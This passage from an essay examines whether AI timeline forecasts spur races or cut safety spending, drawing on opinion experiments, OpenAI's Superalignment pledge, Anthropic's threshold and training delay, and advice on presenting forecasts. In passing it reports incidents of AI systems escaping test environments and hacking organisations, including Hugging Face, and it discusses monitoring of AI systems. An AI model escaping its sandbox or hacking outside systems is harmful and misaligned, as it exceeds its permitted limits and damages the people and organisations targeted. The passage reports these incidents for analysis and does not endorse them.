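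The scenario probably did move prices, since several professional market watchers thought so at the time. We can't tell how much from a single day that also had bad news about tariffs. A better test would compare the companies that the scenario described as losers with similar companies that it left out, because the tariffs should have affected both groups. The market was already nervous. AI had set off several sell-offs over the previous year, and an essay published earlier that month by the AI executive Matt Shumer, which compared the moment to the weeks before the pandemic reached America, had 85 million views according to Fortune (2026). Citrini's readers had been watching real products improve for months, and the scenario may have made a vague worry more specific.

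Four days after the scenario appeared, the trading firm Citadel Securities also published a rebuttal, in which it blamed the alarm on ignorance of basic macroeconomics, according to *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

The fall was the opposite of what the writer in the online discussion feared. Citrini's scenario gave investors a date by which AI would be very capable, and they sold shares. They seem to have reacted more to the predicted consequences than to the date. Investors have a reason to buy if a forecaster predicts that AI companies will earn a fortune in 2028, but a reason to sell almost everything if the forecaster predicts that the same technology will make consumer spending collapse. They might still have moved some money from companies that AI was likely to hurt to the companies developing it, which would speed up development even as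 the market fell. The overall figures for that Monday can't show whether they did.

### The talks of 2026

In 2026, when some forecasters expected AI research to be automated within about a year, the United States and China opened a dialogue on AI, and there was talk of "joint guardrails". If short forecasts mainly drove governments apart, relations between the two countries should have become steadily more competitive as the predicted dates drew closer. The dialogue is consistent with Katzke and Futerman's argument that rational rivals would rather both hold back than race.

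The reasons for the talks are hard to establish. The forecasts may have alarmed officials, but officials may equally have been reacting to what existing models could already do, to the risk that an accident or a cyberattack would set off a crisis, or to both governments' wish to improve relations on trade and other matters. As with the missile gap, forecasters and officials were watching the same technology, so they could have become alarmed independently. The archives that might settle this will probably not open for decades.

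Countries can also hold talks while they race. Kennedy asked Congress for ten more submarines in the same message in which he promised to try again for disarmament and said that the United States would reduce its arms as tension eased. He meant the build-up to strengthen his position in negotiations, and it continued for years. Better evidence of restraint would be a limit that required one of the two countries to give something up, such as a cap on the size of a training run or inspections of its data centres.

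Even without such a limit, a regular dialogue could make a false forecast less dangerous. A government that overestimates its rival could discover its mistake, and the rival could correct it without the public humiliation that, in Naftali's view, pushed Khrushchev towards Cuba. But a rival that benefits from exaggerating its strength, as Khrushchev thought he did, would have little reason to correct the mistake.

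## Evidence on whether forecasts raise or lower support for safety

Experiments can test part of premise 2, which holds that people who expect transformative AI soon will invest less in safety. Researchers can randomly assign people different forecast dates and compare what they then want done. But the people who answer surveys do not run laboratories or foundations. The evidence on those organisations is a handful of decisions and some incomplete budget figures, and nobody can be certain what they would have done with a different forecast.

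### An experiment with three dates

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran the most direct test, reported in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The date given was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The fourth group, the control, read no timeline. Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own jobs and other people's, and rated their confidence in those estimates and their worry about losing work. They also rated their support for policies including limits on automation, a universal basic income and money for retraining.

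Shorter timelines generally did not alarm people more, and they raised neither concern about technological unemployment nor support for any of the three policies. Construal level theory might have predicted otherwise, since it holds that people think about distant events abstractly and near ones concretely. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three groups that had read a date, those people were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but did not differ from it in their support for the policies.

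Only the 2060 date significantly raised people's worry about losing their jobs within ten years. In UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), an article from Menon's university, the researchers suggest that 2060 may have seemed more credible than a warning of imminent disruption. The result could also be due to chance, since three independent comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, have about a 14% probability of producing at least one. A significant result for 2060 and an insignificant one for 2026 also do not show that the later date worried people more, because the two effects could be almost the same size.

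The experiment was large enough to detect big effects but not small ones. If the groups were equal, each had 610 people. On a yes-or-no question that divides the public evenly, the difference between two groups that size has a margin of error of nearly six percentage points. A date that raised support for retraining by three points could easily have gone unnoticed, but a 15-point increase would almost certainly have shown up.

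Reading "2026" had no detectable effect on people's demand for retraining in this experiment. This is evidence against both fatalism and a push to action as responses to short forecasts. Demand should have fallen if the forecast made people fatalistic, since retraining takes years to pay off, and risen if it prompted them to act.

However, the texts hardly changed people's views about when the job losses would come. Reading a forecast of 2026 doesn't give someone a short timeline unless they believe it, so the experiment may be better evidence about premise 1 (that a credible forecast makes people more confident that AI is near) than about premise 2. The readers' doubts were reasonable, since the date was less than three years away, and as 2026 ends, AI has not replaced the teachers and nurses.

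A forecast of short AI timelines would still be news to most people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a spring 2026 survey in which respondents predicted when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037.

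An average effect of zero can also result from people moving in opposite directions. In an earlier experiment, Arntz and Blesse gave people research findings on how automation was likely to affect the labour market. The information reduced concern overall, but it shifted groups' policy preferences in opposite directions depending on their prior beliefs. If a short forecast made worried people more worried and sceptics more dismissive, Menon and Zhang's averages would look much as they do.

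The experiment was also about jobs, and people can fear unemployment without fearing that AI will escape human control, or the reverse. Those who fear unemployment want an income or a new skill, while those who fear losing control of AI may want developers to stop. The participants were members of the public, whose opinions affect safety investment slowly, through elections and legislation, whereas a foundation that reads the same forecast can cancel a programme the next week.

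### What changes people's minds when dates do not

The dates may have had so little effect partly because people were already pessimistic. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found that they knew little about AI and automation but were widely pessimistic about their effect on jobs. Demand for government action was already substantial. AI has nevertheless not become a strongly polarising issue in these countries, so people may lack a reason to treat the problem as urgent, and Menon and Zhang's results suggest that giving them a date is not enough.

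Warnings of extinction do not seem to mobilise people effectively. *From Catastrophic to Concrete (2025)* describes message tests with 1,063 people in which risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The paper's explanations include people's reluctance to think about death and their tendency to underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling, known as exponential growth bias. This bias is a particular problem for timelines because forecasters often get their dates by extending an exponential trend, and the resulting date looks absurd to a reader who pictures a straight line.

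In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the worry that talk of a distant catastrophe draws attention away from the harm AI does now. They ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants remained highly concerned about current problems even after reading dramatic warnings. Forecasters who warn of catastrophe are therefore unlikely to take much public support away from campaigners against biased or unreliable AI, though the two groups may still compete for the same grants.

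The tone of a message can also affect support for regulation. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, fearful messages about AI catastrophe raised people's sense of the risk more than hopeful ones did, but hopeful messages raised support for regulation more, partly because they made people more confident that regulation would work. Fear had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development.

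Explaining the risks of AI may raise support for safety more than forecasting a date does. In a pilot study by Wilson, people spent about three minutes reading an article on superintelligence based on an analogy by Ajeya Cotra. Afterwards, 52% were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. These figures are far larger than any in Menon and Zhang's experiment, but the two studies are hard to compare. People who have just read a persuasive article can usually guess what the researcher hopes to hear, and a pilot is little evidence of how long the change lasts.

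Incidents may raise support for safety more than forecasts do. In late July 2026 the consultancy Engagious played a script about AI risk to focus groups of conservatives and liberals, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. The script said people should worry because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had issued warnings. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Forecasts resemble these warnings because listeners have to take somebody's word for what will happen. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) calls the effect sizable. But the consultants changed other parts of the script at the same time, and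 focus groups are small, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

Bottan and Preuss (2026) registered another trial, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, in which they planned to show 1,500 people short videos about whether technology replaces workers or makes them more productive, and then ask them about AI regulation and redistribution. They had posted no results by late October. The trial will not settle whether forecasts raise or lower support for safety, because its videos cover economics and give no dates.

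### OpenAI's 20% pledge

AI developers control safety investment more directly than voters do, and in July 2023 OpenAI made what was then the most prominent promise of such investment by a developer. It said that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and that nobody yet knew how to control it. It set up a "Superalignment" team under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike to solve the core technical problems within four years. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, to be provided over those four years.

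In this case, the stated reason for spending more on safety was a forecast of short timelines, which is the opposite of premise 2. The four-year deadline was also consistent with the forecast, because it fell before the end of the decade.

In May 2024, about ten months after the announcement, Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to 20%.

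The pledge covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If its total later grew tenfold, OpenAI could keep the pledge with 2% of that total. OpenAI also published no schedule, so outsiders could not tell in any given month whether the team was getting its share.

By Leike's account, the team lost out to products. Premise 3 describes this kind of pressure, although a company with no view about superintelligence can also prefer products to research. Nothing suggests that OpenAI gave up on the team because it thought superintelligence was further away than before, or so close that safety work was hopeless. The forecast was enough to get OpenAI to make the promise, but not to secure the computers for the team when others in the company wanted them.

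### Anthropic's threshold and its six-week delay

By 2026 many employees of the leading developers were using short forecasts to argue for more caution. In July, 1,386 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier (2026)*, which noted that the companies thought they could be close to automating AI research. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing the frontier of automated AI development. Signing a statement is easy, and this one did not ask any employer to slow down first. The statement cited the competitive pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. Still, people who had become fatalistic or wanted only to win would have had little reason to sign.

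Under Anthropic's safety policy, a forecast can by itself trigger precautions. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company reaches a threshold if it observes or expects a doubling in the speed of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have at the baseline rate. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and a continuation of the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. Counting expectations makes sense because benchmark results show faster progress only after the research that produced it is over.

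The evidence put existing models close to the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. On 10 November Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. It did not say which models it meant or how much acceleration it expected, and a few days earlier it had redacted material from METR's assessment, including forecasts for future models.

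Once the threshold is reached, Anthropic plans to record critical AI development work, use AI to watch for dangerous behaviour by staff and AI systems, and do ambitious research on security. The policy also lists more demanding measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. So a forecast can trigger the precautions that Anthropic is willing to take whatever its rivals do, but not the ones that might make it lose its lead.

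On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was holding back its next model for six weeks or more. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, would begin in January instead of November. Amodei said Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work in recent months, mainly from the teams responsible for pretraining, reinforcement learning and running the models, and was moving more than 100 others.

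Anthropic decided to delay its model before it declared the threshold met, so the declaration cannot have caused the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October, two weeks before the declaration, disclosed a recent decision to delay pretraining by more than a month to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The same expectations of an acceleration could still have led to both the delay and the declaration.

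There is some evidence that forecasts raise support for safety. Amodei called for slower AI development in September, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports two reasons. AI had begun to help build its successors, and Hugging Face had been attacked. Amodei combined the two in a forecast that within six to twelve months misaligned AI agents might be able to build lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It is not clear that either the prediction or the attack would have been enough without the other.

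The delay also followed a series of incidents. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists six between July and September, including Anthropic's discovery that its model Claude had hacked three organisations during tests. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei denied that any specific incident or concern had led to the delay. His denial does not rule out that the incidents together contributed to it.

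### How much six weeks buys

Amodei called the delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group suspected that this estimate was slightly too low. At that rate, each day's delay in pretraining postpones those capabilities by one to two hours. The effect is small because the company's other research continues, including the search for better algorithms, and the next model will benefit from it whenever training starts.

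A second measure looks more effective. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable. The estimates below are from Lifland and from Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), which use versions of the same forecasting model. Both assume that developers keep to the wait for as long as AI is speeding up its own development.

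| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |

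A wait applies to every new model, so the delays add up, but researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but none of these measures would add nearly that much time.

Delay is only one form of safety investment, though, and probably the least important one here. McAleese roughly guesses that a year of alignment research lowers existential risk by one percentage point, so two or three extra days would lower it by less than a hundredth of a point. More than 100 additional people working on safety could lower it far more, even if the next model arrived on schedule. The security work also needs to be finished before there is a new model to steal, and delaying one training run can ensure that even if it hardly slows the field.

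Tech Trenches questions how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can check the new one, and Anthropic released new models on 9 November as usual. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Part of that rise may have come from funds that had to buy the stock because it was joining major share indexes at the close, so the rise is weak evidence that investors like caution. But it does suggest they did not see the delay as a serious loss.

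OpenAI and Anthropic both cited the approach of much more powerful AI as a reason to put more into safety, so developers who expect it soon do not always put in less. Two companies are too few to show what is typical, especially since Anthropic was founded by people who had left OpenAI and says that safety is its purpose. OpenAI's pledge also looked impressive for its first few months. A fair test of Anthropic's pledge would be whether the transferred staff are still working on safety a year from now, and whether the company extends the delay if the security work is unfinished in January.

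### Safety budgets while forecasts shortened

Premise 2 seemed most plausible for foundations, and one of them said its budget depended on forecasts. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a foundation financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for work that changed its assumptions about the future of AI, including when AGI would arrive. It thought it might be paying too much or too little attention to AI, and said that finding out would change how it allocated hundreds of millions of dollars. FTX and the fund collapsed two months later, so AI safety lost one of its richest supporters for reasons unrelated to timelines.

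Spending on AI safety appears to have risen, but the available figures measure different things and cannot be added together. The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours estimated that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. McAleese estimated that one foundation, Open Philanthropy, spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy offered $40 million for technical safety research in one round of applications. Governments had spent very little on AI safety before 2023. In April 2023 Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, and in 2024 the US Congress allowed up to $10 million for an American counterpart. In 2025 the British institute and its partners launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. For 2026, the best sign of growth is the staff transfers at Anthropic.

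Forecast timelines shortened over the same years. Cotra's median date for transformative AI moved 12 years earlier between 2020 and 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI (2024)*, a survey of 2,778 researchers, reported at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would be capable of tasks such as building a payment-processing website from scratch. By late 2026, some forecasters expected AI to take over AI research itself within about a year. There is no visible general retreat from safety, though there should be by now if short forecasts caused one.

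But safety funding and forecast dates could have moved together without either affecting the other. ChatGPT and GPT-4 alarmed both forecasters and ministers. Britain announced its taskforce less than six weeks after GPT-4's release, when anyone could see what the model did without consulting a forecast. Donors who had invested in AI companies also had more to give as those companies grew. Even without any news, steady growth would explain much of the rise in funding, since a field that expands by 25% a year triples in five years.

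Politics can also reduce support for safety. In 2025, as forecasts of AGI within a few years were getting more attention than ever, the Trump administration removed "safety" from the American institute's name and gave more weight to competitiveness. It would be a mistake to attribute either this shift or the British funding to short timelines.

A rising total is consistent with premise 2, that people invest less than they otherwise would. Safety spending might have grown twice as fast, or half as fast, if everyone had expected AGI in 2060. The total also doesn't show whether funders dropped slow projects for fast ones, which was the more convincing part of the argument. The length of grants would be better evidence. If funders responded to short forecasts as in the worked example, the share of money going to doctoral programmes and basic theory should have fallen after about 2022, and the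 share going to projects of a year or two should have risen.

The cleanest test would repeat Menon and Zhang's experiment with grant-makers, giving each the same imaginary budget but a different AI timeline. But only a few dozen people decide where most of the philanthropic money goes, too few for a randomised trial to detect any but a very large effect. Their written reasons for past grants are more promising evidence, especially where a funder recorded its timeline before deciding.

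## How researchers can communicate forecasts with care

No one has established whether timeline forecasts often start races or reduce spending on safety. Forecasters therefore have reason to take easy precautions that would help if they do. Some of these precautions also help with the more ordinary problem of readers inferring claims the forecaster never made.

### Whether to give a date

Forecasters can keep a predicted date private if they fear that publishing it will attract competitors. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), one participant recalled a confidential talk in 2018 by about two people close to the foundation Open Philanthropy. The speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on secrecy. They expected that others would otherwise conclude that AI was worth getting involved in, but not that it was dangerous.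 A drawback of this secrecy was that seven years later people were still arguing about what the foundation and its advisers had believed.

Another participant in the discussion wished that people with secret beliefs would publish a hash of them, a short code computed from a text. Nobody can recover the text from the code, but anyone who sees the text later can check that it matches. A hash would let forecasters prove in 2030 what they had believed in 2026, but it would not warn anyone in the meantime.

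A milder option is to publish the warning and leave out the date. The PauseAI US leader who wants less talk about timelines argues that dates frighten newcomers without helping them act, and tempt readers to quibble with the forecast instead of facing the evidence. The leader has also seen people abandon projects that might have done the most good around 2029, spend months looking for faster ones, and end up with worse ones.

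Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think the arrival date of superhuman AI is unknowable. In an online supplement, *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, they consider it an easy call that such AI would be lethally dangerous, but a hard call when it will arrive. When the physicist Leo Szilard warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939, he could not have said that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years. Forecasters have also done badly with AI. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated arrival of general AI moved from 2049 to 2037 to 2033 in two years. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so that July.

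These failures are a good reason not to give confident dates, but a weaker reason not to give rough ones. Yudkowsky and Soares want humanity to react soon because there may not be much more warning, which is itself a rough forecast. Planners need at least a rough forecast too. For example, an official who proposes an inspectorate that will take four years to set up has to say how likely it is to open in time.

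One reader replied similarly to the campaigner, saying that many of the people who could make the most important decisions do not expect very capable AI within a decade, and that forecasts backed by some evidence had already drawn governments' attention to the danger. The reader added that a specific date can rouse people who think of AI as vaguely inevitable and hope for the best.

The right choice probably depends on the audience. The date made no clear difference to support for policies in Menon and Zhang's experiment, so a campaigner addressing the public may lose little by leaving it out, but a government planner who isn't given a date would lose much more.

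Sometimes a numerical forecast would not help planners. In 2015 an analyst had to estimate the size of the 2025 market for carbon-fibre car parts. Reasonable assumptions gave answers that differed more than a thousandfold, so the analyst explained this in the introduction and gave readers a flowchart of what might happen and how to respond. AI forecasters could do the same for questions on which their models give almost no guidance.

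### Who sees it first

Forecasters can also share drafts with careful readers first, so that errors and oversimplified versions do not spread. Ajeya Cotra tried this in September 2020, when she posted *Draft report on AI timelines* for people in AI safety. The draft estimated how much computing power it would take to train a transformative model, mainly by comparison with the human brain, and when somebody would be able and willing to pay for it. Cotra wanted comments but asked readers not to share the draft widely "in a low-bandwidth way", for example by posting its main graphs on Facebook or Twitter. She warned that the numbers were still changing and might contain errors, and the conclusions were not yet Open Philanthropy's official view.

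At least one reader, Rohin Shah, took the request seriously. He posted a summary that he planned to run in a newsletter on AI alignment, and removed the graphs because they would be easy to share in that way. But he left in the median dates, in bold, and a single year is even easier to share than a graph. The dates were 2052 for having enough computing power and 2050 for transformative AI. Shah's summary was long and careful, and it included Cotra's range of plausible medians, from 2040 to 2080, but a reader who remembered only one thing from it would probably have remembered 2050. Cotra's draft was more than 200 pages long, and the research group Epoch AI later published a guide to it with its own diagram.

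The warning about the official view did not work very well either. Yudkowsky recalls Open Philanthropy staff telling him that the report represented the foundation's thinking, and that his institute should expect funding decisions to rest on roughly such views. Another participant, who had worked at a research centre that the foundation funded, agreed that a median of about 30 years fairly summarised its beliefs in 2020. This participant remembered a staff member refusing to reveal a belief in case grantees adapted their views to it. The participant doubted that the date much affected grants for technical research, but still thought some communities had deferred to the foundation a great deal.

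*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective from Astral Codex Ten, reports that the date people took from Cotra's draft now looks about 20 years too late. Cotra's request about sharing the draft seems to have affected what people copied more than what they believed, though nobody can know how the draft would have spread without it. Since readers will shorten a forecast anyway, forecasters might do better to write the one-sentence version themselves and include the range.

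Holding a forecast back for expert review has a different drawback. Tom Davidson's successor to Cotra's model allowed for AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. A colleague who worked on the model says its basic argument existed by December 2021. Davidson then spent a year adding features, answering comments and checking the results, and the report came out two months after ChatGPT. The review probably improved the report, but for about a year most people could not read an argument that might have persuaded them to prepare sooner.

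### Why one date misleads

A forecast date means little without the question forecasters were asked. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports researchers' forecasts for two nearly identical milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" is reached when, for every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Yet the median date was 2047 for the first milestone and 2116 for the second.

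The form of the question also affected the forecasts. Half the participants gave the years by which they thought a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived. The other half gave the probability that it would arrive within a set number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group put the 50% date 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away.

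| Milestone | What researchers had to supply | Date with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | A year for each probability | About 2040 |
| High-level machine intelligence | A probability for each year | About 2057 |
| High-level machine intelligence | Both versions combined | 2047 |
| Full automation of labor | Both versions combined | 2116 |

The organisers do not know what caused the 69-year gap between the milestones. They told participants to assume that science would continue without major disruption only in the question about tasks. Participants who answered the question about jobs had first considered truck drivers, surgeons and other workers, and had tried to think of an occupation that machines would take over last. Either difference could have led them to give later dates. A newspaper could cite this survey to report that AI will overtake humans in 17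 years, or that it will take 93 years.

Forecasters can reduce the confusion by stating the definition beside the date and by asking the question in more than one way. Some findings hold even when the wording changes. For example, the later of the two answers about high-level machine intelligence was 34 years, which was still shorter than the combined figure of 37 years from the 2022 survey, so researchers had come to expect it sooner.

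A single date also hides how unsure the forecaster is. A 2026 essay argued that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones, because well-informed experts disagree and many of them are individually very uncertain. Kokotajlo is well known for short timelines, but his distribution at the time for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was very wide. It peaked in 2028, had a median of 2030, and gave a 10% chance to dates more than 25 years away. If he had answered "four years", most people would have understood something like three to five. The essay also said that people treat a named year as a deadline and feel entitled to complain if nothing has happened by then.

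The newspapers that misreported the AI Futures Project's new model that January show what can go wrong. One headline, quoted by the AI Futures Project, was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". A careful statement of Kokotajlo's forecast would have been:

> Daniel Kokotajlo gives a 28% chance that AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before the next US president takes office in January 2029. He gives a 63% chance that this will happen by January 2033, and a 24% chance that it will not have happened by January 2037. His median is now 2030, but it was 2028 when he published *AI 2027*.

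This leaves out the destruction of humanity because the distribution covers only what AI will be able to do. It is also too long for a headline, but an editor could have used "AI may match top experts by 2029 but probably won't, forecaster says".

Many people find probability distributions hard to use. One reader of the essay said that explaining a distribution to friends would take an hour and a large napkin, but that "between 2030 and 2040" seemed uselessly vague. The essay's author suggested telling people that leading forecasters cannot rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. Another reader proposed giving three numbers, the median and the dates by which the chance of arrival reaches 25% and 75%, since American colleges report applicants' test scores in a similar way. The first reader thought three numbers would confuse most people even more.

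A wide range also lets people pick whichever part they like. The essay compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as normal because the experts also think it may not erupt. Astral Codex Ten noticed the same reasoning among critics of Cotra's model, who concluded from its flaws that they had nothing to worry about, even though its main error was to predict AGI too late.

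### Missed dates and false alarms

A dramatic forecast that fails may make people ignore the next one. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried about this in *What if the timelines are correct?* (2025), where he wondered whether powerful AI might arrive by the end of 2026 or in 2027. He had mostly recommended measures useful on any timeline, such as independent testing of AI models and better monitoring of the economy. These would almost certainly not be enough if time was very short, but he feared he would regret stronger measures if powerful AI came later.

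One of those measures was to dramatise specific ways people could misuse AI, so that policymakers would pay attention. If the misuse never happened, Clark thought, the people who had warned of it would look like Chicken Little, and the public would be less likely to listen next time. The warning might also give someone the idea of misusing AI in that way, which is an information hazard even if every date in the warning is wrong.

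A warning can be right even if the disaster does not happen. Suppose an eruption would do ten times as much harm to an unprepared town as an unnecessary evacuation. The town should then evacuate whenever the chance of an eruption is above 10%. If it evacuates at 20%, and the estimate is accurate, four out of five such evacuations will prove unnecessary, but all of them will have been the right decisions. People sometimes accept this. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* recounts that officials evacuated the area around La Soufrière, a Caribbean volcano, in 1976 and the feared eruption never came, but later assessments judged the decision justified. Failures to warn people before eruptions in Colombia, Japan and New Zealand brought lasting criticism.

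The more confident a forecaster was in a date, the more trust they should lose if it proves wrong. Suppose a reader trusts two forecasters equally, and one gives a 90% chance of transformative AI by the end of 2027 while the other gives 20%. If 2027 ends without it, the reader should favour the second forecaster by eight to one, because the second gave that outcome an 80% chance and the first gave it only 10%. But if the reader remembers only that both warned about 2027, both will lose credibility.

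Experiments with weather forecasts suggest that stating the probability helps. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants repeatedly decided whether to salt a town's roads against overnight ice after seeing a temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid that sometimes gave false alarms. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015) reports that false alarms only moderately reduced the 354 participants' willingness to follow advice. People were more likely to trust and follow warnings that included a probability.

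Another experiment found that plain recommendations were better than probabilities at getting people to carry on as normal, but worse at getting them to take precautions. A plain instruction to take precautions sounded certain, so people lost faith in it after false alarms. Forecasts that gave both a probability and a recommendation had most of the advantages of each. Explaining how the forecaster had turned the risk into a recommendation did not seem to be an adequate substitute for giving the probability.

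These results may not carry over to AI. People in a weather experiment make many decisions and see the outcome of each, so they can learn from experience what a 30% chance means, but transformative AI will arrive at most once. Forecasters can give people some of the same experience by also predicting smaller milestones that people can check within six months to two years.

People may also dismiss a warning because nothing like it has happened before. *How to stop being surprised by unprecedented weather* describes the October 2021 floods in Nepal, where people reportedly disbelieved the warnings at first because they thought a flood could not happen so late in the year. The paper suggests that forecasters use special wording for unprecedented events or compare them with past ones. An AI forecaster might mention the Olympiad gold medal that superforecasters had thought so unlikely. It is small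 compared with transformative AI, but people can look it up.

The title of *AI 2027* shows how hard it is to choose between warning people early and avoiding a date that may prove wrong. One critic thought its authors should have set the story between 2028 and 2030, because once 2027 passed, many people would dismiss them as wrong again and miss the point. Another reader replied that responsible forecasters should warn of a serious danger that could come much sooner than people expect, even if the chance is below 50%. Lifland explained that the story was nearly finished by the time Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028, and changing its dates would have been a lot of work. Both readers had a point, and a subtitle giving the probability would have met part of the criticism without changing the year.

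### Which reasons to give

Forecasters may have good grounds to withhold measurements that would help a rival, and to consult others who have the same information before releasing it. Most of the reasons behind a forecast carry no such risk. The most useful one to publish is the assumption that would change the predicted date most if it were wrong.

The assumption that looked most doubtful in Cotra's model was the amount of computing power needed to train a transformative model. She told AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety, that her estimate spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. An estimate that wide can still support a forecast, because exponential growth turns a huge range of computing power into a much smaller range of dates. If effective compute grew tenfold every year, it would grow by 22 orders of magnitude in 22 years.

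AI timeline forecasts depend heavily on how fast effective compute grows. Astral Codex Ten reports that Cotra's and Davidson's models assumed growth by a factor of 3.6 a year, but later data showed a factor of 10.7. A millionfold increase takes about 11 years at the lower rate and less than six at the higher one. Most of the error came from algorithmic progress, which the models assumed was about 30% a year but was closer to 200%. With the newer figures, Davidson's model predicts AGI in 2030.

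Cotra said openly that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model, and that her estimate came mostly from one paper about image recognition. This let critics find the weak point. One noticed that her forecast depended heavily on an estimate she had little confidence in. Another, Marius Hobbhahn, correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she expected. He also complained that the model used single values for important quantities it should have treated as uncertain. That made the model overconfident, and it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast in early 2026.

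Despite her candour, 2050 became the number people remembered. A forecaster who wants readers to notice a weak assumption probably needs to put it next to the date, for example "2050, or much earlier if algorithms improve faster than they did in image recognition".

Forecasters should also report their model's results separately from their own beliefs. In the AI Futures Project's August update, the model with Brendan Halstead's estimates gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, partly to allow for factors the model might have missed. Readers who trust the model more than his judgement can ignore the adjustment. The group also reported that its three methods gave very similar dates. Its members found this encouraging but admitted that they might have unconsciously chosen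 inputs that confirmed their existing views.

### What to tell people who have to decide

Researchers can help officials decide what to do by explaining how different decisions would change the probability of an event. Sarma and colleagues observe that a 20% chance is of little help without this explanation. They recommend conditional forecasts, such as how the expected date would change under different investment or diplomatic policies. Such forecasts would also be less likely to become self-fulfilling, because readers would see that the outcome depends partly on what they do.

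They end with four principles for making decisions while the date remains uncertain:

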